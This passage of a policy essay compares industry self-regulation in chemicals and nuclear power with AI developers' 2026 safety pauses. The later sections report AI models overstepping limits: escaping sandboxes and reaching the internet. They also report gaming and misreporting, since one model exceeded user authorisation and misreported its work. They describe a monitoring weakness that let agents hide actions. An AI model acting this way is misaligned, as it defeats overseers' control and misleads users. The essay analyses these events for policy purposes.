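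Over the same period, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, which on its own could have made Responsible Care look like a success. Studies of AI pledges have the same difficulty, and it may be harder to solve there. King and Lenox could use pollution figures that the law required every large factory to publish, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

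Companies in their study chose whether to join, and some might have joined because they already expected to struggle with their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. In the working paper's example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead a company to join without directly changing how much its Louisiana plant pollutes. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of cuts.

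The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

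One possible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, voluntary programmes work better when they help companies avoid their own losses. An AI developer has a similar reason to stop its model deleting a customer's files, but less reason to stop it helping a stranger make a weapon.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that after the industry set up the programme, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others, as members had hoped. But if a pledge makes the public slower to blame the companies that signed it, it may weaken the reputational penalty that is supposed to enforce the pledge.

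In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's defenders said the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, members had to obtain outside certification for Responsible Care as a whole. King and Lenox had hoped that this kind of change would help the programme succeed.

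Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either. Both studies could have missed a small effect, but they give reason to doubt that the auditors in the White House accord will make a large difference by themselves.

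### The nuclear operators' institute

Self-regulation has a better reputation in nuclear power. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their plants. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO monitors their operating data, visits the plants and passes on good practice. Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

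Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, consider INPO a major reason why American plants became safer and more reliable. The plants' output rose from less than half of the maximum possible in the early 1970s to almost 91 per cent in 2010, and the country has had no comparable accident since Three Mile Island. It is hard to know how much of this INPO caused. Output measures reliability more directly than safety, and the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in a working paper that when nearly every company in an industry joins a programme at once, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with.

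Oversight of nuclear plants has also had failures. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999) that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up for years despite oversight by both the NRC and the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). James Ellis, a former head of INPO, wrote in a presentation that self-regulation was "not perfect and not sufficient".

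Nuclear operators had unusual reasons to watch one another. A utility executive told his colleagues after Three Mile Island that each of them was "a hostage of every other licensee", because an accident at one plant might turn the public against all of them, and there were other ways to generate electricity. Regulators also controlled what utilities could earn, so a plant could not profit greatly from cutting corners. Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with banking, which governments regard as too essential to close.

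The government could also act on what INPO found. According to NRC material on the institute, the commission is required by law to verify that operators comply with federal safety regulations. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. They quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Insurers add to the pressure by using INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

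Other industries have considered copying INPO. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, a presidential commission concluded that the oil industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depended on its worst performers, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* supported a similar body, noting that BP had also considered itself committed to the highest safety standards before its well blew out.

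Frontier AI shares some of these features, since there are only a few leading developers and a disaster at one would probably damage them all. But they compete directly for customers, nobody limits what the winner can earn, and no American official can withdraw a licence to train or sell a model. In nuclear power, newcomers have been slower to cooperate. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that these companies were trying to make money and would question anything that did not directly help them do so.

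The NRC is planning fewer plant inspections, which Nieh has defended by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But the regulator's oversight may be one of the reasons self-regulation works, so reducing it could make self-regulation less effective.

The INPO case therefore supports the claim that the threat of regulation gives soft instruments force, but that threat was specific, because the NRC could close a plant within the month. AI developers have mostly faced a vaguer threat, that Congress might someday pass a law, and the president has promised not to stifle them. The vaguer threat may still have some effect. On 3 December 2026, a month after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the accord's signatories accepted dates for carrying it out. The timing fits the argument, although there is no evidence that the election persuaded them.

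### The training pauses of 2026

The best recent evidence that developers can restrain themselves comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training work and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models the company meant to release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

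OpenAI paused work again in September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a research model that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and internal use with tools for its most capable models. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

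Anthropic's pause was narrower. It wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

No official is known to have ordered these pauses, and they delayed the companies in a fast-moving market. This counts against the view that competition always outweighs caution. But OpenAI stopped both times after a model had already got out, so it was responding to a problem more than taking a precaution. By the end of August, state and federal officials were also investigating the company. OpenAI may have acted out of concern for safety, fear of these officials, or both.

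OpenAI's policy may also have played a part. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". In September the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI would break its policy if it kept training such a model without adequate safeguards, so its apparently voluntary restraint may partly be compliance with California's SB 53.

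The public has had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the repairs. On 23 October the company published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes new offline training environments and an exercise in which its own AI agents tried to break out. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and said the agents had discovered no route to the internet that an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, a claim that does not rule out harder routes.

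METR and another evaluation group, Redwood Research, provided some outside scrutiny. The day before OpenAI's post, they reported several weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). As far as is known, OpenAI did not need any outside body to approve the new defences before it resumed training.

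OpenAI's August pause did not solve the problem, which matters more than how short it was. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later a model in training reached the internet. The September repairs look more thorough because OpenAI tested them by attacking them, but the company alone decided when they were good enough.

### The release OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In OpenAI's tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had planned to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. It made the announcement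 a day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most useful.

This decision is stronger evidence of restraint than the pauses, because the model had not yet harmed any customers. It also seems to go beyond OpenAI's written promises. The 2025 policy sets firm requirements for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but lists a model's ability to undermine safeguards only as a subject for research. Unless OpenAI had since added a rule about deception or exceeding instructions, it could probably have released the model without breaking the policy. The decision therefore shows that a developer can restrain itself, but not that a soft instrument caused the restraint.

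OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve the model. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a worse product, and customers it harms may leave or sue. Like the chemical companies that prevented explosions at their own plants, OpenAI would have borne part of the loss itself. Shelving the model also cost OpenAI less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month.

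Outsiders cannot easily tell what safety standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations. OpenAI had released that predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which Britain's AI Security Institute found was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The company may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently, such as better safeguards around GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI itself tested GPT-6.1 Astra, set the passing standard and can decide by the same process to release a later version. It would face a harder choice over a model that served its users perfectly and endangered only other people, especially if a competitor were about to release a similar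 one.
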